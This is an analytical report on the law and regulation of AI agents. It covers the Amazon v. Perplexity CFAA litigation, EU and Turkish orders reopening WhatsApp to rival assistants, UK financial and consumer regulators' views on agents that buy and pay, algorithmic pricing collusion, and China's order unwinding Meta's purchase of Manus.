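Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon while the customer is signed in. According to the appeals court's account, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The connection to Amazon runs from the customer's own browser.

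Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that a browser sends with its requests. The label would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and cease-and-desist letters, then sued under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), Amazon also alleged that the assistant's requests looked like ordinary browsing, that it breached Amazon's terms of service, and that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

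Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep its customers in front of advertisements, which AI agents "don't have eyeballs to see". It told the appeals court that an agent directed to shop on Amazon does nothing different from a person visiting the site with a web browser, according to Mealey's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

#### The injunction

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), she found the question close but thought Amazon would probably win. MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* quotes her finding of "strong evidence" that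 Perplexity's Comet browser entered the site with users' consent but without Amazon's authorisation. On this reasoning, Amazon can refuse access to an agent's maker even if a customer has let the agent use her account.

The order barred Perplexity from using agents to reach Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which put it on hold on 16 March (stay quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

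#### The appeal

At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested one could say "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

The court lifted the injunction on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a company must show under the CFAA that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, did so without authorisation or beyond it, and obtained information as a result, and that the loss came to at least $5,000 within a year. The panel decided the case on the first requirement, intentional access. It took "access" to mean entering the computer system itself, and held that "whoever" in the statute refers to a person,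 not a software tool. It was therefore the customer who entered Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's agent.

Because Perplexity had probably not accessed anything, Amazon's refusal to authorise it no longer mattered. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a customer's permission overrides a platform's objection, although the result favours the customer. On the public interest, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the panel as finding that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

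The ruling does not give agents a right to enter. It concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court judged only Amazon's chances of success, and Wilson Sonsini notes that it left claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs) open. The court did not order Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon remained free to block them by technical means. By September it was also blocking Muse, Meta's AI, from its store.

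#### The case since August

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It alleged that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against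 Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had narrowed the suit but would let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

Judging by the panel's reasoning, both sets of claims look like attempts to work within the August ruling. An employee who signs in to Amazon to study or test the site is a person, and so can "access" a computer in the panel's sense. And if the assistant on a phone reaches Amazon from Perplexity's servers rather than the customer's device, Perplexity can't rely on the fact on which it won its appeal. The law could then treat two agents differently because of where their software runs, even if they make the same purchase for the same customer.

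### Regulators that make platforms open up

Amazon went to court to keep an agent out. Competition authorities have meanwhile ordered Meta to let AI assistants in.

Companies use the WhatsApp for Business API to connect their own systems to Meta's WhatsApp and exchange messages with customers. ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and several smaller services used it to offer their assistants on the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms to exclude firms whose main offering was AI, while its own assistant, Meta AI, remained on WhatsApp. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, the ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to services already on WhatsApp, but other businesses, such as airlines, could still use AI to answer customers' questions.

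The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta in December 2025. On 9 February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections and said it intended to intervene before the investigation ended (European Commission, *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*, 2026). On 4 March Meta readmitted rival AI assistants to WhatsApp for a fee. In April the Commission objected to this arrangement too and extended its case to Italy, where the national competition authority had acted earlier (PPC Land, *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*).

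On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

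To impose interim measures, the Commission needed to show a probable infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It provisionally found that Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023, and that it abused that position by shutting out rivals. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge of competition, argued that the market could tip before a normal investigation finished. She added in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta had given "no convincing justification" and only had to go back to what it had done before. The Commission had last imposed interim measures in 2019.

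Meta had previously allowed rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, which helped the Commission's case. In *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?*, Klotz and Rama of the law firm Steptoe expect the final case to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp and whether losing it eliminates effective competition. They explain that a dominant firm's initial refusal to grant access is normally an abuse only if access is indispensable to competitors, but that the threshold is easier to meet when the firm withdraws access it has already given. This difference could discourage platforms that expect trouble from agents from ever admitting them.

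Meta said it would appeal (Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*), but ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by July (t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp*, 2026). In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored real access (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Turkey's Competition Board has imposed a similar order that bars Meta from making access economically unviable.

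#### Operating systems and phone apps

The EU's Digital Markets Act also imposes a standing duty to open platforms to other firms. Article 6(7) requires very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" to give other firms free and effective interoperability with the operating system features that the gatekeepers' own products use. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for the Android features available to Google's Gemini assistant. This could matter more to agents than the WhatsApp order, since an agent that can't operate a phone's functions is at a disadvantage to one that the phone's operating system supports.

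The duty has an exception for security. A gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system, but they must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify them.

In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of a phone assistant on a ZTE handset. The assistant operated other companies' apps by reading the screen and tapping it as a person would. Within days users reported that Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, was logging them out. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and restricted its use in financial apps. The dispute resembles Amazon's with Perplexity, except that ByteDance gave way almost immediately.

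### When is refusing an agent legitimate?

Cyber security agencies warn organisations about the dangers of giving AI agents broad access to their systems. The Commission stopped a dominant company from closing a channel to its rivals, treating the refusal of access as a probable abuse. These positions are largely compatible because they address different parties. For example, a bank can keep OpenClaw off its computers and still want a choice of assistants on WhatsApp.

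An assistant on WhatsApp's business interface is a contact that receives the messages a user sends it. Unlike Comet, it does not act inside the user's account with the user's permissions. A regulator can therefore order Meta to admit ChatGPT to WhatsApp without exposing anyone's other chats.

The hard cases are those where a customer and a platform both have a claim to the same account. Four questions would help decide them.

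| Question | Assistants on WhatsApp | Comet on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights does the agent use? | Its own, as a contact | The customer's, inside her account |
| Does the platform's own assistant remain? | Yes, Meta AI | Yes, Amazon has a shopping assistant |
| Is the platform dominant? | Probably, in the Commission's provisional view | The hacking claims do not depend on it |
| Would a narrower limit deal with the risk? | Probably, since access had worked before | Possibly, if the agent identified itself and the customer confirmed each order |

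The last question seems the most useful, because it helps distinguish a security reason from a pretext. Amazon's complaint that private account information reaches Perplexity's servers describes a specific risk. Amazon could address this risk by admitting only agents that keep such information on the customer's device, and by holding its own assistant to an equivalent standard. If a platform refused every outside agent, even those that met its conditions, its security argument would be much weaker.

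Platforms such as Amazon can't set narrower limits for agents they can't recognise. But Perplexity did not want to identify its assistant to Amazon, which would have used the information to block it. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would probably need a second rule restricting what platforms may do with that information. China's identity codes for agents cover only identification.

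No existing procedure has one judge decide all four questions. Under the CFAA, a court asks who entered and whether they had authorisation. It hardly considers whether the refusal was reasonable, except when weighing the public interest in an injunction. Under competition law, security can count as a justification, but only once an authority has established that the firm is dominant. A medium-sized shop that blocks every outside agent would probably never have to justify doing so.

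## Agents that buy, pay and give financial advice

An agent that can access a shop or a bank can spend its user's money there. In the UK, this mainly concerns the FCA, which regulates finance, and the CMA, which enforces consumer and competition law. Both rely on laws that Parliament wrote with people and companies in mind.

### Five steps to a savings account

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a company commits a crime if it carries on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that in November 2026 the FCA named five activities that could bring an agent's maker under regulation: payment services, financial promotions, information services, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA added that a company can't escape the rules by calling itself a technology provider, and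 that Parliament decides which activities are regulated.

A saver has £20,000 in her current account and asks a personal agent to find a better return. The agent reads her balance, compares savings accounts, recommends one that pays 4.5% for a year, opens it and moves the money. Its maker is a technology company without FCA authorisation. The table applies the FCA's list and general UK law to each step. The entries are interpretations, and small changes to the product could alter them.

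| Step | Does the maker need authorisation? | Who answers if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reads her balance at her bank | Probably, as an account information service | The maker, if it misuses or leaks the data |
| Compares savings accounts | Probably not if it only sets out the rates; the rules on financial promotions may apply if it urges her to sign up | The maker, if the comparison misleads her |
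| Recommends one | Probably not for a cash account; probably yes for a fund or shares | The maker |
| Opens it | Probably not for a cash account | The new bank for its terms and identity checks; the maker for wrong details |
| Moves £20,000 | Probably, as a payment service | Her bank, if she did not authorise the payment |

Recommending a cash account usually needs no authorisation because the UK's rules on investment advice don't cover cash deposits. If an agent suggested a fund of shares instead, its maker would probably be giving regulated advice. The two conversations would look much the same to the saver, and an agent told only to find "a better return" could move from recommending accounts to recommending funds without anyone at the company noticing.

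The payment is more clearly regulated. A company that starts a payment at a customer's request, from an account the customer holds at another firm, normally provides a payment service. The position is less clear if the agent runs on the saver's own phone and taps through her banking app as she would. The maker could argue, as Perplexity did about shopping on Amazon, that the customer is the one acting. A US appeals court accepted a version of that argument, but it was interpreting an anti-hacking law, and UK payment law applies a different test.

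Suppose the agent overlooks that the account locks her money away for a year, and she needs £15,000 in March for a house deposit. The new bank described its account accurately, so it probably owes her nothing. She could claim that the agent's maker misled her or was careless, but the maker may reply that she read the summary and approved it. If an authorised firm had given her regulated advice, she could complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but she might have to go to court against an unauthorised technology company.

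Fraud raises a different problem. Banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise, unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. But if the saver let her agent make transfers, and hidden instructions on a web page made it send money to a thief, it is unclear whether she authorised that payment. Her bank would see a payment from an agent she had approved, even though she never wanted to make it.

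Firms the FCA already regulates, and their senior managers, remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. The firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to avoid foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support customers' financial objectives. A saver who uses her bank's agent is therefore probably better protected than one who uses a technology company's agent for the same job.

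A product can also cross the regulatory perimeter after launch. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that helps people understand their household spending and later starts to recommend loans or help with applications, by which point its maker may have become a credit broker. The FCA plans to keep assessing agents as they change, so a maker can't rely for long on the answer it got at launch about whether its product is regulated.

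### How the four regulators' position hardened

The FCA and the CMA belong to the DRCF, along with the ICO and the communications regulator, Ofcom. In their foresight paper of 31 March 2026, the four regulators agreed that existing rules apply to agents. The DRCF also pointed out that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, making it hard for the user to follow. The law firm Ashurst identifies this "action bundling" as a new risk, because the agent takes several legal steps in one flow that the user never sees.

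The four regulators' joint statement of 30 October carried more weight than the March paper, which was not a policy document, because in it the regulators set out how they think the law applies (DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026)). They welcomed personal agents but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They said that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026)), and that they "will not hesitate" to use their powers if they suspect a breach.

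The March paper had said almost the same about responsibility, so the October statement did not change the law. But after October, a company could hardly argue that it had thought the regulators' views were only early thinking.

On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers about its work on personal agents. The regulators wrote that some firms had been constructive, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". They expect firms to approach them early, meet the requirements before launch and check later product changes against them. They also want to hear early from companies, such as banks and telecoms firms, that plan to work with an agent's maker.

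The quotation comes from *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), a blog post by Tom Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service. He mentions Meta's Muse as an example of the agents the letter is about. No company is named in the quoted criticism, so it is an inference that the regulators meant Meta, though Muse launched in the UK only eight days later.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed on 24 November and includes the list of activities used in the savings example. According to The Paypers, the FCA is most worried about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. It also expects clear disclaimers about the limits of any financial information a model gives, backed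 by safeguards in the product.

### Muse comes to Britain without its banking features

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on the same day. The agent had been available in the United States since September and had more than 10 million downloads, Seers reported for Reuters in *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*. Users can ask it to shop, chase a refund or renew their car insurance.

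Unlike the American version, the British one can't access users' bank balances, investments or mortgage information to give personal financial guidance or suggest a budget. A Meta spokesperson said the company wanted to connect Muse to UK banks, but only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. The FCA named no company in its statement, and neither it nor Meta reported an order to remove the features. Meta apparently held them back because it might need a licence.

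Faults in Muse may also explain why the banking features are missing, though Meta gave licences as its reason and nobody involved has cited the faults. According to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*, in the week before the launch Reuters reported faults that Meta's own staff had found. In one case Muse sent a message containing random bank balances. Most of the faults reportedly came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

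Arranging car insurance can also need FCA authorisation. Whether Meta would need it probably depends largely on how Muse arranges the insurance and whether Meta earns money from the sale. If Muse only fills in a form on the insurer's website for a user who has already chosen a policy, Meta's role is small. If insurers paid Meta to send them customers, the case for authorisation would be much stronger.

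Two other regulators obtained changes or promises before the launch. Meta amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA, whose chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said the changes made them fairer. She added that the CMA now had to "examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice" (LBC, *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the data protection regulator, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The CMA (2026) expects similar products to reach the UK within months, so other companies will probably study these arrangements to see what regulators want.

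Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes Muse's safeguards. Muse asks for approval before every purchase, and users can't switch this off, though they can let it do other tasks without asking. A separate "security agent" checks its actions against the permissions the user has granted. Muse can log in to a service without the model seeing the password, and it ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. These limits are sensible if they work as Meta describes, but the CMA has not yet checked whether they do.

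Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Currys and easyJet are among the companies that have agreed to give Muse access to their apps. If a shop has no such connection, Muse uses its website instead, which could lead to disputes like the one between Amazon and Perplexity.

### What a business owes its customers

The CMA had already published guidance on 9 March for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. The central rule of *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) is that a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

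Most of the guidance applies this rule to ordinary jobs. An agent that handles refunds, for example, must respect customers' legal rights as well as any longer returns period in the shop's own terms. A suitable person should regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers, and the business should correct its instructions quickly if the agent keeps getting the rules wrong.

One of the CMA's examples is very close to the savings agent. In a company's comparison service, an AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The company must disclose how much of the market the agent has searched, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. If the savings agent looked at 12 of 60 banks, and three of the 12 paid its maker a commission, the saver should learn both facts before she chooses. Otherwise she might mistake the best rate among those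 12 for the best rate available.

In a policy paper summarised by Ashurst, the CMA describes a hypothetical agent that watches prices, negotiates, switches providers and buys things for its user. The CMA's safeguards include training the agent to disclose important information, obtaining the user's confirmation, and accepting liability for what the agent does.

A company that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to impose these fines without going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA has opened 20 investigations under the new powers. Since April 2026 it has settled seven cases, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered redress of over £2.3 million. Its six newest investigations are into Ryanair, Euro Car Parks, Microsoft, Virgin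 Atlantic, Trainline and Red Driving School. Cochrane does not describe any of the six as a case about an AI agent, so the CMA's enforcement so far does not yet show how it would apply its powers to agents.

### Agents that learn to charge more

Sellers can also use agents to set their prices, which falls under competition law. On 2 March 2026 the CMA announced an investigation into the hotel chains Hilton, IHG and Marriott, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. The CMA suspects that they shared sensitive information, including prices, through a tool run by the data company CoStar, which it is also investigating. It may find that nobody broke the law.

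Two days later the CMA published *AI and collusion* (2026), a post on how algorithms can affect competition. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* explains some of the risks the post described. Competitors who have already agreed on prices may use software to carry out and police the agreement. They may also give their data to the same tool, which then coordinates for them. Or each may use an algorithm that reacts so predictably that rivals learn that undercutting it is pointless. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) notes that fines can again reach 10% of worldwide turnover and that companies may also have to pay damages.

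Predictable algorithms are the hardest to deal with, because prices could rise without any agreement. Suppose two shops pay £8 for the same kettle, and competition would normally hold the price near £10. Shop A's agent tries £13 and shop B's agent follows. When A drops to £12 to win customers, B does the same the next day, and both earn less. If this happens often enough, both agents may learn to stay at £13, although neither shop told its agent to cooperate and the agents never exchanged a message.

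In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues put simple learning algorithms in a simulated market, where the algorithms repeatedly set prices and learned from the profits. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another. When one cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war and then gradually returned to the higher price.

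Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran similar experiments with language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. A shop could therefore raise its prices unintentionally by including a harmless-looking sentence in a prompt.

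Both studies took place in simulated markets, which are much simpler than real ones. Lewis Silkin makes the same point in *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) about the behaviour that the DRCF described in March. Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns pricing software in general. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations. In areas with two or three stations, profit margins rose only when all of them had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used it, so they may have misclassified some.

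UK competition law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between companies. It is hard to find either in the kettle example, where each shop just bought an agent and told it to make money. A regulator could instead argue that a shop accepts the arrangement if it sees its agent settle at a high price and leaves it there, but that would be difficult to prove. Comparing an agent's prices with those in a competitive market might also be difficult, because often nobody knows what those would be.

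### Knowing whose agent is paying

A bank or shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know who sent it. According to The Paypers, the FCA wants firms to prepare for customers who use agents by working out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liability they would take on.

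The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on the long-term effects of AI on retail finance and published in July 2026, examined the identity problem in more detail. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, a bank needs to verify both the person who grants the authority and the agent that uses it. Consumers must be able to limit and withdraw that authority. The UK has no definition of an agent's identity, so industry groups are writing their own standards for particular uses. The Review warns that these standards may not work together, in which case a saver's agent might be able to prove its identity to one bank but not another.

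China's identity codes for agents go further on this point, but they don't show that the user wanted a particular purchase, which is what disputes will usually be about.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the private body that oversees firms trading securities for customers. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, it warned that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or take so many steps that their reasoning is hard to reconstruct. It suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, decide where a person must step in, track the agent's actions and restrict what it may do. The report creates no new duties and deals mainly with agents that brokers use themselves. The FCA, by contrast, has begun to ask what a firm should do when the agent belongs to the customer.

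### Would people let an agent buy for them?

The DRCF's *Consumer Interest and AI* report, which followed the October statement, includes survey evidence. In one survey, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after a single mistake. These figures are a rough guide at best, because Lewis Silkin, which reports them, does not give the country, sample size or date of either survey. FCA-commissioned research indicates that about a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they have set (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

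The 11% and the one-fifth aren't directly comparable, because people may accept an agent that works within limits they set but still refuse to let one place an order. Survey answers also don't predict behaviour very well. Muse's downloads show that millions of people will try an agent, but not how many let it spend money.

People's caution also depends on what they could lose. The DRCF found that consumers worry much more about a payment they can't reverse than about a bad café recommendation. Respondents wanted approval before an agent acts, confirmation before it buys, spending limits and a clear off switch. In the last three steps of the savings example, an agent that chooses, opens and pays with these controls would be quite a different product from one without them.

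### Whether existing law is enough

The FCA plans no extra rules for AI and says existing frameworks already reduce many of the risks (FCA). The Mills Review broadly agreed. It recommended no AI-specific regulation and called the current framework a strong foundation, according to Freshfields (2026). UK Finance (2025), which represents banks and other financial firms, argued that new rules should not come prematurely and should address specific points of real uncertainty.

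But the Mills Review also found a gap in regulation. According to Aveni, a company that sells AI software to financial firms, the Review used the term "advice-like support" for highly personal financial help from AI models that falls outside the current regulatory perimeter but may closely resemble regulated advice. The Review recommended that the FCA examine how its rules on advice, arranging deals and promotions work when a customer deals with an AI continuously. Aveni points out that widening the perimeter could also make it harder for firms to offer cheap financial help.

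Many firms want clearer guidance rather than new laws. Members of TheCityUK, an industry body, asked the FCA for targeted clarity on how existing rules apply. Small companies and sole traders told the DRCF that they needed clearer guidance on privacy law. Lawyers are uncertain too. CMS's *AI shopping agents* calls the application of UK consumer law to such agents "uncertain and untested", while Bristows asks whether an AI agent is an "agent" in the legal sense.

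The answer to that last question can affect whether a user is bound by a purchase she did not authorise. Suppose she tells her agent to spend no more than £50, and it buys a £500 jacket. If the law treats the software as a tool, she has placed the order herself and is probably bound by it. If the law treated it like a human agent, the result would depend on whether the shop could reasonably believe that the software had authority to spend so much. The answer may not matter much for a jacket bought online, which she can usually return within 14 days, but that right does not generally cover flights, and easyJet is one of Muse's partners.

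Officials have also admitted doubts. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes remarks that the biggest issues will include how users securely consent to multiple transactions and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent ones. The speaker added, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents." In the United States, Warner (2026) urged the Treasury Secretary in a letter of 2 June to bring together a broad group to provide clarity on agents in finance, arguing that the lack of clarity holds back innovation and puts financial institutions and their customers at risk.

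The claim that existing law is enough is convincing when a company misleads its customers, because the CMA's guidance sets out fairly precisely what a comparison service should disclose, and the threat of a fine gives the service a reason to comply. It is much weaker when nobody has lied. Regulators hold that deployers remain responsible for their agents, but if an agent stays within its permissions and still sends the saver's £20,000 to the wrong place, that principle doesn't settle how her bank, the agent's maker and the recipient's bank should divide the loss.

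UK payment law already settles who bears the loss when a thief uses a stolen bank card. The customer normally loses no more than £35, and the bank bears the rest unless the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent. Banks therefore have a reason to detect fraud, and customers know roughly what they risk. A similar rule for AI agents would have to define gross negligence when a user gives software a standing permission to pay, and say whether the bank could recover its money from the agent's maker.

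## China's order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

Rules on payments, personal data and autonomy concern what an agent does, but a government may also care who owns the company that makes it. On 27 April 2026, China ordered the reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus, four months after the deal closed. China gave no reasons in the order, and earlier official statements contained no complaint about the agent's behaviour.

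### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong, who leads Manus, started his first software company in Wuhan around 2015. He started his Beijing company, Butterfly Effect, in April 2022, and its engineers developed the early version of the agent, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by Chambers, which produces guides to law firms. Around 2023 the group set up a Singapore company with the same English name. Xiao still held 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025.

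Manus opened to invited users in early March 2025. Asia Times describes promotional footage in which the agent screened ten CVs, found a New York property within a budget and compared the share prices of three chip companies. According to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), Chinese state media and commentators celebrated Manus as the country's next DeepSeek.

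Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million funding round for Manus in April and May, and one of its partners joined the board. Press reports valued the company at about $500 million, a figure Manus did not confirm. The US Treasury then asked questions about the round, and Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* describes this as an investigation. The Treasury enforces the outbound investment rule, which since January 2025 has banned some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI, and required investors to report others.

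Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in June and July 2025. According to Chinese media reports summarised by Asia Times, it cut its mainland team from more than 120 people to about 40 core members, whom it relocated. It also cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked Chinese internet addresses from its website.

Critics call such moves "Singapore washing". *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that American funds worried about the outbound rule often ask Chinese founders to dissolve their Chinese companies, relocate key staff and stop serving Chinese customers. These steps reassure Washington, but Beijing may see them as a plan to take technology out of China.

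By December 2025 Manus reported more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue and 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was "joining Meta".

### Four months between purchase and order

Neither company disclosed a price. Press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion, although Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*, which carries an AFP report, describes $2 billion as the announced price. Meta promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese owners and no operations in China, according to the Associated Press report in Michigan Public's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

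Lawyers also disagree about whether the deal had closed. O'Melveny reports that it closed in December and that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when the order came. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) and Asia Times call it a "proposed" acquisition. If the deal had closed, the parties must reverse it rather than just abandon it.

On 6 January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that commerce ministry officials were assessing whether Manus had needed an export licence to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell itself to Meta. The review was preliminary and might not lead to a formal investigation, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder (2026). Two days later the ministry's spokesperson, He Yadong, confirmed that it would examine whether the purchase complied with the laws on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, China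 Daily reports.

In March officials called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the two men could not leave the country afterwards, according to Quartz (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and on 2 April the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the situation. Several news organisations found sources for the restriction, but no authority has confirmed it. Meta said in March that the deal met all legal requirements and that it expected a positive outcome.

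China issued the order on 27 April, weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning body, published a one-sentence decision from the office that runs foreign investment security reviews. According to the English version in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal.

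O'Melveny describes this order as the first under China's 2021 rules to reverse a completed deal. The review system goes back to the mid-2000s, but officials have rarely used it. Tao's *No more middle ground* (2026) names only two earlier examples: the American investor Carlyle's bid for the machinery maker XCMG in 2005 and a deal between the Chinese retailers Yonghui and Zhongbai in 2018.

### The legal route to a company in Singapore

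Meta is American and Manus was formally a Singaporean company, and China has never officially explained why its law applied to the purchase. Lawyers have inferred the legal basis from the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which the office enforces.

The Measures cover investment that foreign investors make in China "directly or indirectly". If an American company buys a Cayman Islands holding company that owns a factory in Shenzhen, it has invested in China indirectly, because it now controls the factory. Meta's purchase of Manus is harder to classify, because most of the business had left China before Meta bought it.

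Accounts differ on how much of Manus's original Chinese company remained. Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved it. A lawyer quoted by the state broadcaster CCTV said it still existed but had kept only minor functions, according to Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*. If Morgan Lewis is right, Meta arguably bought no Chinese business, unless the move to Singapore and the sale count as one transaction. The CCTV lawyer treated the two roughly that way, arguing that the founders had first moved the business between companies they controlled, but that the later sale still fell within the review. Chambers finds a similar reading plausible but stresses that the decision doesn't spell out such a test.

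Article 4 of the Measures requires a foreign investor to notify the office before taking "actual control" of a company in certain fields, including important information technology, internet services and key technologies. An investor has control if it holds at least half the shares, or a smaller stake that gives it major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Meta had bought the whole company, so it clearly had control. The Measures don't list specific technologies, so the office was free to decide whether an AI agent belonged in one of these fields.

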